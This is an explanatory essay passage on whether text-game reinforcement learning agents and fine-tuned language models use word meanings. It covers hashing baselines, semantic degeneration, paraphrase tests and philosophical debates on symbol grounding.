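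The update formula from the previous section shows the same thing for a single turn. In that section's example, going down with the lantern raised the value of "down" by 1.95. With a whole-state code, the other 1,023 values do not change. If the vector consists of three codes of equal length, each shared code contributes one third to the dot product, so the value of "down" rises by 1.30 in situations that share two codes with the first and by 0.65 in those that share one. There are 7 × 7 × 15 = 735 situations that share none, so one attempt changes the value in the other 289.

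Adding up contributions doesn't always work. A lantern makes "down" a good command only if the trap door is open, and the scoring network has to learn such combinations from experience. The choice of parts matters too. DRRN-LoG without encoders also had two separate codes, but one of them changed whenever any remembered description changed, and the agent did no better than the one with a single code. HASH had an advantage because its texts left out distant details. For example, opening the mailbox outside the house changes the true state code in every room, but not the description of the living room.

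Gu and colleagues did not test DRRN-LoG with HASH's three codes in place of its encoders. That test would show how much of DRRN-LoG's 0.36 depends on reading words at all. HASH reached 0.34 without any record of the past, so reading words may contribute very little on average, though *Zork I*, where DRRN-LoG led by almost 16 points, could be an exception.

### Shared words or shared meaning

Gu and colleagues think the drop without encoders confirms the importance of language, and they describe the encoders as "semantics-preserving". But DRRN's encoders learn only from reward, and they tend to give similar vectors to texts that share words, which may not share meaning. "A closed trap door" and "an open trap door" have most of their words in common but call for different commands, while "take lantern" and "take lamp" mean the same and share only a verb.

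Replacing every word in a game with a fixed nonsense word would test whether an agent uses the familiar meanings of words. "Lantern", for example, would become "blicket" throughout, in both observations and commands. Texts that shared words before would still share them, and each word would appear just as often and alongside the same words in coded form. Only the familiar meanings would be lost, so an agent that scored lower on the coded game must have been using them.

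For DRRN, we can predict the outcome without running the test. Its encoder starts from random weights, so the vector for "lantern" is as arbitrary as the one for "blicket". The coded game is therefore the same learning problem, and DRRN should score the same on average. (DRRN reads words in pieces, which links related forms such as "painting" and "paintings" from the start, so the code would have to replace pieces rather than whole words.) Gu and colleagues' result therefore can't show that DRRN needs the English meanings of words, because DRRN never had them. It needs value learned in one situation to carry over to others that resemble it.

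That resemblance is still related to meaning. The games' writers understood the situations they described and used similar words for similar ones, so an agent that follows the wording benefits from their understanding without having any of its own. During training, DRRN can also learn that "down" has a high value when "lantern" is among the player's belongings, and apply this to a new text. This is more than HASH does, which only recognises whole texts, but DRRN would learn the same association if "blicket" replaced "lantern" throughout the games.

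Experiments outside text games also suggest that reusable parts matter more than familiar words. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared agents that received instructions as sentences with agents that received a separate code for each instruction. As the number of instructions grew, the agents with codes did much worse, while the agents with sentences learned even faster. Agents also did worse with a code that held the same information as the sentences but had no reusable parts. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) replaced messages such as "go to the red door" with numbers. One of its two agents did 32% better with the messages than with the numbers, but the other showed no significant difference.

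Neither experiment replaced the text word by word. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) replaced every content word with an invented one for a language model trained on simple stories. It measured how closely the model's internal representations matched people's brain responses to sentences. The match was 0.115 with invented words and 0.107 with real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This measure does not involve playing games, but the result suggests how much structure a text keeps without its familiar words.

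The word-for-word code would be most informative for an agent that already has knowledge of words when it starts the game. MPRC-DQN is one candidate, since it uses fixed word vectors pretrained on ordinary text. *An Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Text-based Games* (2022) reports that most agents either train their word vectors from scratch or keep adjusting pretrained ones during play, so many others would not qualify.

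### Agents that write their own commands

Memorising also becomes harder when the agent has no list of valid actions. In the playthrough from Gu and colleagues, a cyclops blocks a staircase, and the agent gets past by entering "odysse". The cyclops flees at the name of Odysseus, his father's enemy in Greek legend. A person has to think of that name, but the agent only had to pick it from a list.

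KG-A2C partly writes its own commands. For *Zork I*, it chooses one of 237 patterns and fills the gaps from a vocabulary of 697 words, which allows about 115 million combinations. During training, however, it still learns from the valid-action list as a set of correct answers. When Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht removed this training signal, the agent scored no points on *Zork I* in the same number of steps, because reward alone was too rare to teach it which commands make sense.

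Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, replaced the list with a language model. They took GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained on web text, and trained it further on 426 transcripts of people playing 590 text games, none of which were among the 28 test games. The resulting model, CALM, generates 30 possible commands from the last two observations and the command between them. DRRN then learns from reward which of these to choose, while CALM's weights stay fixed so that it doesn't overfit to one game. In the *Zork I* living room, CALM's commands include "move rug", which uncovers the trap door, while commands made of random words include "eat troll with egg".

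| Agent | Source of its commands | Average share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| DRRN | valid-action list | 13.0% |
| KG-A2C | patterns, with the list as a training aid | 10.8% |
| DRRN with CALM | GPT-2 trained on human play | 9.4% |
| DRRN with CALM, no pretraining | the same network trained only on human play | 6.8% |
| NAIL | handwritten rules | 5.6% |
| DRRN with a simpler CALM | counts of word pairs in human commands | 5.5% |
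| Random choice | CALM's 30 suggestions | 1.8% |

Without the list, the agent with the most knowledge of language did best. On eight games it even beat both DRRN and KG-A2C. Yao, Rao and colleagues suggest that CALM leaves out valid commands that no person would try, such as "throw egg at sword". Pretraining seems to explain much of the result, though the 6.8% comes from a single run per game. Pretraining alone was not enough, as GPT-2 without the transcripts failed to produce commands the games could recognise.

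This is better evidence for the use of meaning than the drop in DRRN-LoG's scores, because CALM has to match verbs to objects in games it has never seen. Familiar pairings such as "open" and "door" explain some of its success, but the version that relied on word pairs scored little more than half as much and had particular trouble with longer commands such as "open case with key".

However, CALM's knowledge affects only which commands DRRN can choose from. Because CALM's weights are fixed, the same recent texts always lead to the same 30 suggestions. DRRN could in principle learn to choose among them from hashed text, as it did with the valid-action list.

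## The view that pretraining supplies meaning and reward training can damage it

CALM's designers kept its weights fixed during play. One general reason to do so, according to Gruppi and colleagues, is that training on one game's reward can overwrite the word meanings a model learned in pretraining, a loss they call semantic degeneration. An earlier experiment suggested that an encoder learns little about language from reward alone.

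### What an encoder learns from reward

*Zork I* and *Zork III* are the two most similar games in Jericho, so anything DRRN learns about language from one should help with the other. To test this, Yao and colleagues trained agents on *Zork I*, froze their encoders and retrained only the scoring network on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. HASH, whose random codes contain nothing learned from *Zork I*, scored about 0.3 out of 7. DRRN scored lower, even though its encoders had trained on *Zork I* for 100,000 steps.

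This fits Yao and colleagues' warning about overfitting to one game's scoring. They also plotted the vectors for situations along the game's solution. The agent had seen the first 30 often and had never reached the last 170. DRRN's encoder put the unfamiliar situations in a separate region, regardless of how similar they were to familiar ones.

Their remedy was the version of DRRN that also learns to guess the command linking two observations. This second training task, known as inverse dynamics, works as follows:

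1. The encoder fₒ turns the observation before the command, o, and the observation after it, o′, into vectors.
2. A small network combines the two vectors into a prediction of the command's vector.
3. A decoder, which is a network that produces text, uses this prediction to assign probabilities to possible commands.
4. The loss is L = −log p(a | fₒ(o), fₒ(o′)), where a is the command the agent actually gave.

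Suppose the first text mentions a closed trap door, the second mentions an open one, and the command was "open trap". The loss is about 0.1 if the decoder gives that command a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01. To reduce the loss, the encoder has to keep the difference between a closed door and an open one in its vectors, even if the agent has never scored a point from the door. The temporal-difference loss doesn't require this. A further term trains the decoder to recover each command from the command's own vector. If the task were only to match the command's vector, instead of predicting its words, the encoders could succeed by giving every text the same vector.

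With encoders trained this way on *Zork I*, the agent scored about 1 point on *Zork III*. Agents that learned *Zork III* from scratch scored about 0.4 after ten times as many steps. On *Zork I*, the agent's best playthroughs in three runs scored 54, 94 and 113 points, an average of 87, while no run of any other agent scored above 55.

The score of 87 is weaker evidence about representations than it looks, because the agent also received the inverse dynamics loss as a bonus reward. This rewarded it for reaching events it couldn't yet predict, which may be how it found the extra points. It didn't earn them reliably, and its final average was 43.1, compared with 39.4 for DRRN. The bonus may also have contributed to the transfer result, since an agent that gets further in *Zork I* reads more of its text. Still, the test on *Zork III* shows that an encoder can learn something reusable from a game's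 text if it is trained to do more than score points. Pretraining applies a similar idea on a much larger scale, with ordinary text in place of game transcripts.

### Frozen and fine-tuned language models

In Gruppi and colleagues' tidying games, frozen language models such as Albert and RoBERTa outscored hashing. These two models learn to fill in missing words during pretraining. The researchers also trained agents whose language models they fine-tuned on the game's reward.

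In a typical game from this set, TextWorld Commonsense, a dirty whisk is on a chair, with a dishwasher and a cutlery drawer nearby. After training, the agents played some games with vocabulary from training and others with new vocabulary. The table gives their scores as a share of the maximum, along with the DRRN scores that the researchers list for comparison.

| Encoder | Easy, familiar words | Easy, new words | Medium, familiar words | Medium, new words | Hard, familiar words | Hard, new words |
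|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Word vectors | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Frozen Albert | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Frozen RoBERTa | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| DRRN | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In the medium games, the hashing agent fell from 0.58 to 0.15 when it was given new words, while the agent with frozen Albert fell only from 0.66 to 0.65. We would expect this if pretraining supplies useful meanings. Unlike a hash function, a pretrained model can give a text about an unfamiliar object a vector close to those of similar objects.

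The other columns are less favourable to pretrained language models. In the hard games, which have six or seven objects to put away instead of two or three, Albert fell from 0.41 to 0.16, below the agent with simple word vectors. DRRN also did slightly better than frozen RoBERTa on new words in the medium games. The hashing agent scored much lower on easy games than on medium ones with familiar words. This is hard to explain and makes its results look less dependable. Pretraining helps with new words in these games, but a more capable language model doesn't always help more.

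Agents using the language models Albert and RoBERTa scored substantially lower during training when the models were fine-tuned on reward than when their weights were frozen, both in the tidying games and in *Zork I*. Gruppi and colleagues found the same pattern in four more Jericho games.

The researchers then tested trained agents on reworded games. In one version, a paraphrasing program rewrote the text. In another, they replaced words with synonyms or broader terms from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations. With frozen RoBERTa, the agent scored about as well as before. With fine-tuned RoBERTa, its score on *Zork I* fell, and the hashing agent couldn't score there at all.

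To explain the decline, Gruppi and colleagues examined how RoBERTa's word vectors moved during training on *Zork I*. The vector for "bloody axe" shifted towards the one for "kitchen". The terms are largely unrelated in ordinary English, but both appear in an early part of the game that earns points. "Egg" and "nest" moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses. These changes may be useful for finishing *Zork I*, but they become a problem when the agent meets a different kitchen, or the same one described in different words.

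The plot is suggestive, but it reduces vectors with hundreds of numbers to two dimensions, which can distort distances. The researchers also didn't test the fine-tuned model with any questions about language. They inferred the loss of meaning from a few shifted words and from lower scores, which could have another cause.

### A moving target

One such cause, which Gruppi and colleagues mention, is that an encoder still in training gives the scoring network a moving target. Suppose the scoring network assigns a value of 10 to the best command in the next situation. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.9, the target for the current command is 9. An update then changes the encoder's vector for the next observation, and the same scoring network now assigns that best command a value of 12. The target rises to 10.8, although the agent has learned nothing new about the game. A frozen encoder can't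 cause this, whether its vectors are meaningful or random.

This would explain why fine-tuned language models trained so poorly without supposing that they had forgotten any English. It also fits the HASH result.

The moving target doesn't explain the differences between fixed encoders. Hash codes and a frozen Albert are equally stable, yet they scored 0.15 and 0.65 on new words in the medium games. It also doesn't explain the transfer to *Zork III*, because Yao and colleagues froze all the encoders for that test, and DRRN's still did worse than random codes while those trained with inverse dynamics did better. It may partly explain the fine-tuned agent's trouble with reworded text. If the agent's weights stayed fixed during the test, the target wasn't moving then, but the scoring network may already have been fragile because it had learned from shifting vectors.

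Gruppi and colleagues didn't include a frozen language model with random weights, which would help separate the two explanations. Its vectors would be stable, and similar texts could still get similar vectors, but it would have no knowledge from pretraining. If an agent using it learned *Zork I* as well as an agent using frozen RoBERTa, stability would be the better explanation for that game.

### When fine-tuning succeeds

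Later work shows that reward can improve a language model's play without an obvious loss of knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) also used the medium tidying games. Its agents chose commands according to a language model's probabilities, which were adjusted directly by reward training. This training raised the success rates of two versions of Flan-T5 from at most 45% to more than 90%. So fine-tuning on reward does not always lead to the poor training that Gruppi and colleagues saw.

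Rewording still lowered success rates. Aissi and colleagues wrote the same information in four formats, which differed in the order of the parts, the use of tags and how closely the text resembled ordinary prose. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters, trained on one format, succeeded 90% of the time with that format and 72% to 79% of the time with the others.

The study's smaller related models give more evidence about the cause. Before reward training, the larger of the two Flan-T5 models produced vectors with an average similarity of 0.998 for different situations in the same format, where 1 means identical direction, but only 0.469 for the same situation in different formats. After reward training, the figures were 0.997 and 0.458, so the model was already grouping texts by format and reward training barely changed this. Accuracy on questions about which object suits a household task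 also stayed about the same, at 48.7% before and 49.0% after, so neither measure shows signs of degeneration.

Aissi and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a loss that pulls together the vectors for the same situation in different formats and pushes apart those for different situations. The larger Flan-T5's average success over the four formats rose from 83% to 89%, compared with 38% for the untrained model. As with inverse dynamics, the extra loss made the encoder represent something that reward alone had not required.

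### Knowing a synonym and acting on it

Many recent agents train in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, where a typical goal is to heat an object and put it somewhere. A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

where R is the total reward for an attempt. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, gave 10 points for success and none for failure, with eight attempts per task. If two attempts succeed, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation about 4.3. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the text the model wrote in successful attempts more likely and the text from failures less likely. The formula Liu and colleagues use also includes a penalty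 for moving too far from the original model's probabilities, which Gruppi and colleagues' loss did not have.

ALFWorld's "unseen" test set has 134 tasks in new rooms with different layouts and object placements, according to *Learning How to Remember* (2026). Liu and colleagues' training raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ALFWorld's out-of-domain tasks from 25.8% to 73.0%. The agent had evidently learned more than a route through particular rooms. But ALFWorld builds its goals from only twelve sentence patterns, which stay the same in training and testing, so success in a new room doesn't show that the agent can follow a reworded request.

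Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*. They wrote 6,554 variants of 226 goals without changing the rooms. A variant of "Put a book in sidetable" could be a question, add a word, as in "hardcover book", or use synonyms, as in "put a novel in the end table". The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, before and after training with four reward methods. The last row shows Mistral Small 3, a larger model that the researchers prompted but did not train.

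| Agent | Original object words | Word added | Synonyms | Synonyms, with translation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no reward training | 22.5% | 19.7% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| PPO | 73.5% | 67.5% | 10.6% | 46.3% |
| GRPO | 68.4% | 66.2% | 19.7% | 43.8% |
| GiGPO | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% | 57.6% |
| StraTA | 89.6% | 85.5% | 15.0% | 44.3% |
| Mistral Small 3, prompted | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% | 56.5% |

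Reward training made the model much better with the original words and slightly better, not worse, with their synonyms. With GiGPO, for example, success rose by 66.7 percentage points with the usual object names and by 7.7 points with synonyms. A few of the synonyms are obscure, such as "cackleberry" for egg, but according to three human judges and a later check, 97.3% of a sample of the rewordings kept the original meaning.

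If semantic degeneration were responsible, the trained models should no longer know that a novel is a book. Kim and colleagues checked by showing each model a synonym and asking it to pick the matching name from ALFWorld's full list of objects. The 7-billion-parameter models were right nearly 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% for guessing, and reward training made almost no difference to their accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same in ScienceWorld, a text game set in a laboratory, where using synonyms cut the average score from 50.9 to 29.9 while the models' knowledge of the synonyms stayed close to its original level.

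So the agents still had the knowledge from pretraining, but often didn't act on it. When the target object was in view, the trained agents took it more than 90% of the time if the goal used its original name, but between 20% and 56% of the time if the goal used a synonym. Kim and colleagues attribute this to partial observability. If the goal is to find a novel and there is a book in view, something labelled "novel" might still be in an unopened drawer. In training, the name in the goal always matched the name in the room, so waiting for an exact match worked well.

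Their translation tool supports this explanation. It leaves the agent unchanged and replaces the unfamiliar word in the goal with the name of an object the agent has seen, once a closer match seems unlikely to turn up. If p is the chance that the current match would beat one further candidate, and k containers remain unexplored, the tool estimates the chance that the match will remain the best as pᵏ. With p = 0.95, that is about 60% for ten containers and 90% for two. With the tool, the agent trained with GiGPO went from 12.1% to 57.6% on synonyms. Much of its skill was therefore intact, and the agent could use it once the goal contained a familiar word.

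Training without reward can also make agents depend on familiar wording. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned by imitating transcripts of successful play. They changed the names of the available actions but kept the descriptions of what each action did. In ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way dropped from 55% to 44% when the new names were synonyms and to 36% when they were meaningless symbols. The same model without this training dropped from 50.5% to 49% with synonyms and 45% with symbols. Any training that always uses the same words for the same things may teach an agent to rely on those words.

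### Transfer to other worlds

A harder test is to train an agent in one environment and use it in another. Liu and colleagues did this with ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, an online shopping simulation called WebShop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that they described in coordinates. After learning from example transcripts, their model had a success rate of 18.0% in ScienceWorld. Reward training in ALFWorld lowered this to 10.0%, even though both worlds involve finding and handling everyday objects. When the reward training was in Sokoban instead, which hardly depends on word meanings, the rate fell only to 13.0%.

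Such a fall may not reflect a loss of meaning, because the worlds also differ in what the agent must plan and how it must phrase commands. Liu and colleagues found that, after training in ALFWorld, the model succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks if it reasoned in writing before each action and 1.0% if it didn't. Adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the observations during training also helped in most cases. With these additions, a model trained in WebShop succeeded in 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 17.0% without them and 21.9% before training.

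Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, got more encouraging results with Qwen2.5. Training in one of five environments raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success in the other four by 3.4 percentage points on average, a small gain compared with increases of up to 65 points in the training environment. Training in ALFWorld improved performance in WebShop from 28.6% to 34.3%, whereas it lowered performance there in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different models and training setups, so the direction of the effect may depend on these. Xi and colleagues also found little forgetting when they trained a model in a second environment. After a model trained in WebShop received further training in a crafting game, its WebShop performance fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%.

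In Xi and colleagues' worst case, a model's success in WebShop fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after training in BabyAI, a simple grid world. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and they concluded that the model had come to depend on the list. WebShop doesn't provide one, and the model often failed to produce a valid action there.

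## The view that neither text nor reward amounts to understanding

A sceptic can argue that a language model never understood words in the first place, whatever reward training does to its knowledge of them, because neither text nor reward provides grounding. The main arguments for this view rest on thought experiments. They don't all use "meaning" in the same sense, so they differ on what a game agent would need in order to understand language.

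### Symbols without meaning

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with some Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back. He recognises each symbol only by its shape. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are a story and questions about it, and the symbols he passes back are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers match a native speaker's, yet he has no idea what the story is about. Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules doesn't understand the story either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

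What is missing, in his terms, is intentionality, the property of being about something. An English speaker knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. An outline of one of his later articles, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, gives the argument in steps:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic: they operate on symbols without regard to what the symbols stand for.
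2. Human minds have contents, or semantics: thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. Therefore a program by itself neither constitutes a mind nor is sufficient for one.

The argument depends most on its third premise. The outline's defense of it is that one formal system allows endlessly many interpretations, and the hash agent illustrates this. One game could have the player move an apple from a fridge to a table, and another, with matching rules, a letter from a safe to a desk. Once random codes replace the texts, the two games pose the same learning problem. An agent could end up with the same numbers in both, so nothing in the numbers alone makes them about apples rather than letters.

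A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This assumes that a person would know about any understanding that went on inside them, which a defender of the reply can reject. But the defender also needs a reason other than the system's good answers to think it understands, since the example is meant to show that good answers aren't enough.

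The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, used "meaning" in a slightly different sense. He asked how the interpretation of a symbol could be intrinsic to a system rather than depend on the meanings in people's heads, as the interpretation of words in a book does. His example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unknown symbols. Someone who already speaks a language might manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as scholars have done with ancient scripts. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language.

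Harnad also proposed a solution, in which a system would first ground its basic words in its senses. For example, it could learn which visible features separate horses from everything it might confuse with them. He expected neural networks to be good at learning such features. The system could then define further words by combining the grounded ones.

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell it in a slightly stronger form. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both people. Even if neither person notices, the octopus's messages about coconuts seem to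 mean nothing to it, because it has never come across a coconut. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a learner can't recover those intentions from the expressions alone without some way to form and test guesses about them.

A text game offers something like such a test. An agent that treats "pitch dark" as harmless soon faces the consequences in the game, whereas the octopus only ever receives more messages. An agent trained on reward is therefore not in the octopus's position. Training on reward does less to meet Harnad's demand, because the agent has no senses. It does nothing to answer Searle, whose argument covers any system said to understand solely because of the program it runs.

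### Meaning as a role among concepts

The octopus argument assumes that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) deny this in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such thing can exist. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once thought they referred to different objects, so the two phrases can't have meant the same thing to them.

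Even ordinary objects challenge the assumption. We can imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that ants make out of scent. Nobody learned the word by surveying these possibilities. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that we recognise them as stamps because of how the concept relates to others. Someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. This is conceptual role theory, which holds that those relations make up most of the word's meaning. When credit cards changed what could count as payment, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

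Text can teach such relations because people's concepts shaped the text, much as an astronomer can work out how gravity behaves from the moon's movements. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. After GPT-3 was given a few colour words paired with the numerical codes that screens use for colours, it could produce roughly suitable codes for other colour words. It had apparently learned from text how the colours relate to one another. On this view, the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but has other parts.

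According to the theory, DRRN loses no meaning in a game where "blicket" replaces "lantern", because it would learn the same associations for either word. This doesn't apply to HASH, which has no representation of a lantern that it could relate to darkness.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that relations between concepts can't by themselves tie those concepts to the actual world, because indefinitely many sets of concepts are internally consistent. A fantasy novel, for example, can be as coherent as a history book. Something else has to explain why a model's concepts fit our world. Piantadosi and Hill partly accept this, since they treat reference as one aspect of a concept's role that matters for some words and not for others. But they reject the idea that a system without reference has no meaning at all.

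### Meaning fixed by causes and training

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a link to the world is needed, and argue that some language models have one. They call this link referential grounding. An internal state is grounded in this way if it is about something outside the system, whether or not anyone interprets it that way. Connecting a word with an image, another word or a database entry doesn't achieve this, because each of those needs a link to the world as well. They raise the same difficulty for Harnad's solution, which ties words to sensory representations.

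Following mainstream theories of how mental states represent things, they set two conditions:

- The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire.
- Evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because carrying that information was useful.

The second condition makes error possible. Smoke can't misrepresent fire. But certain cells in the visual part of the brain evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge.

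Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium either, but we can talk about it because we learned the word from other people. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen similarly argue that a speaker can refer to the Andromeda galaxy by belonging to a community that has used the name for it, and that a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference.

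For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière look to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and the model learns to produce answers like those they preferred. They argue that this training gives the model's states the function of getting facts about the world right, whereas predicting the next word can succeed or fail purely as a matter of text. But raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so training might instead give those states the function of producing agreement with the raters. Game reward doesn't have this particular problem, because the program awards points for entering the cellar when the player is in the cellar, whatever anyone believes.

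Philosophers still dispute the account. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but maintains that the problem is unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, notes that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is. This would be a serious objection to a theory of understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a state can have content without the system understanding anything, just as a brain cell that detects edges doesn't understand edges. They could therefore accept that some controllers have very simple content.

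### Meaning as use

A third reply starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark, quoted in *Machines of Meaning* (2024), that in many cases "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". If so, we should look at how an agent uses a word rather than look for an object or mental state behind it. An agent that turns on the lantern when it enters a dark room, and leaves it off elsewhere to save the battery, would be using "turn on lantern" much as a human player does.

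However, the remark is about a word's use in the language, and a game allows only a small part of that use. People also use "lantern" to ask where a lantern is, to warn someone that it is running low, or to describe one in a painting. DRRN only picks commands that contain the word. HASH does less, since it picks a code and the software sends the matching English command.

The agents that Kim and colleagues trained in ALFWorld could usually match "novel" to "book" when asked directly, but often failed to take a visible book when the task was to fetch a novel. On this view, which treats meaning as a role among concepts, the agents had the meaning of "novel" but failed to apply it, whereas a theory that equates meaning with use implies that they had only partly mastered the word.

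### What text and reward each supply

HASH learns from the consequences of its actions without access to any words. Reward training keeps whatever helps it tell rewarding situations from dangerous ones, so by the two conditions of Coelho Mollo and Millière, some of its internal states may well be about situations in the game. HASH would then be grounded to a small degree without understanding language, which shows that grounding alone is far from enough for such understanding.

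Unlike an agent trained only on reward, a pretrained model has representations that reflect how people relate thousands of concepts. But it has never taken an action in a game and seen the result, and it learned only from text written by people who could act. Piantadosi and Hill say such models lack, among other things, the ability to simulate how their own behaviour would affect their surroundings.

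The result of combining text with reward depends on what the reward changes. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot system in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that the robot carries out. They argue that the robot's body does not ground the language model, because the robot's successes and failures never alter the model. The same reasoning applies to a game agent with a frozen encoder.

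Fine-tuning the encoder on reward can give its representations functions in the game. But in the experiments of Gruppi and colleagues, this kind of training moved the representation of "bloody axe" towards that of "kitchen". A sceptic about meaning and a sceptic about fine-tuning would therefore disagree about whether to fine-tune that agent's encoder. The conflict isn't inevitable, since Aissi and colleagues fine-tuned language models on reward and found no loss of knowledge about objects.

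The shift of "bloody axe" also suggests that grounding need not produce a word's ordinary meaning. In the 2026 final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière added that the contents of a model's states might be partly or wholly "alien", based on distinctions that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. Fine-tuned RoBERTa may have come to represent something like "found on the way to the early points", which was useful in *Zork I* but has no English word.

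### Whether a simulated world counts

Even a well-trained agent has encountered the lantern only as an entry in a game program's records. Terry Winograd developed a program with a similar arrangement, SHRDLU, in 1968, long before Jericho. It obeyed typed English commands to move blocks in a simulated world, and its programmers wrote the rules connecting "red" and "block" to simulated objects. Searle said his argument applied to SHRDLU, among other programs.

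Searle also considered a computer inside a robot. Suppose some of the Chinese symbols entering the room come from the robot's camera, and some of those leaving it move the robot's legs. The man inside still only matches shapes, and he doesn't know that he is controlling anything. A text-game agent is in a similar position, as its inputs come from a changing world and its outputs act on that world. But while the man is given finished rules, the agent develops its own from the results of its actions. For Searle this would change nothing, because the trained agent still performs formal operations. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, this history determines what the agent represents. Photographs of identical twins can look exactly alike, but each shows the twin who stood in front of the camera. Likewise, of two agents with the same numbers, one could represent apples and the other letters because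 they trained on different games.

They also argue that a game can supply something for words to refer to. Pieces and board positions aren't parts of language, and the rules determine whether a statement about them is correct. They cite the example of an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a simulated three-dimensional room. The agent looked at unfamiliar objects, received a sentence such as "This is a dax", and earned reward for later picking up the object named in an instruction. They have little doubt that its words referred to the objects in that room.

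The argument plausibly extends to text games, because the game's state exists separately from the sentences that describe it, even though the agent never sees the objects. If so, it shows only that the agent's word "lantern" refers to the lantern in *Zork I*. Reference of this kind would be enough for chess, because the rules fully define a chess bishop. But "lantern" is an ordinary English word for something that gives light and can burn the hand, and the game imitates only a few of a real lantern's properties. An agent could master the game's lantern and still know nothing about real ones, unless it had learned about them from other text.

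### What "human-like" adds

An agent with some grounded representations might still use words very differently from people. Lake and Murphy (2020) argue in *Word meaning in minds and machines* that a word points to a concept, which is part of a person's knowledge of the world and connects to actual things through perception and action.

In one of their examples, Marjorie says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, then explains that Fred is her dog. Her listener immediately understands, without being told, that someone has to feed Fred and let him out. Similarly, someone who hears "Watch out for the car" jumps back onto the pavement because the word "car" brings to mind what cars look like, why they are dangerous and where they drive.

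Lake and Murphy list five things that a theory of human word meaning must explain. The last column of the table adds a comparable task in a text game.

| What people do with word meanings | An example from Lake and Murphy | A comparable task in a text game |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what they perceive, or understand such a description | saying that a knife is in the wrong place | matching a room's description to what is in the room |
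| Choose words to suit their desires, goals or plans | asking for a knife to cut the butter | writing a command that will bring light |
| Respond suitably to instructions | picking up a knife carefully | fetching a book when the goal says "novel" |
| Make and understand new combinations | "apartment dog" | working out what an "egg key" might open |
| Change their beliefs because of what they are told | learning that dolphins are mammals | avoiding a bridge after reading that it is rotten |

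DRRN with a valid-action list does very little of this. It never writes a command, and a warning about a bridge affects its play only after similar warnings have affected its score. An agent built on a language model can attempt all five items on Lake and Murphy's list, though it must manage the first while perceiving only text. Lake and Murphy thought the language models of 2020 were good at judging which words are similar and poor at most of the rest. Language models have changed so much since then that this assessment is now less useful than the list.

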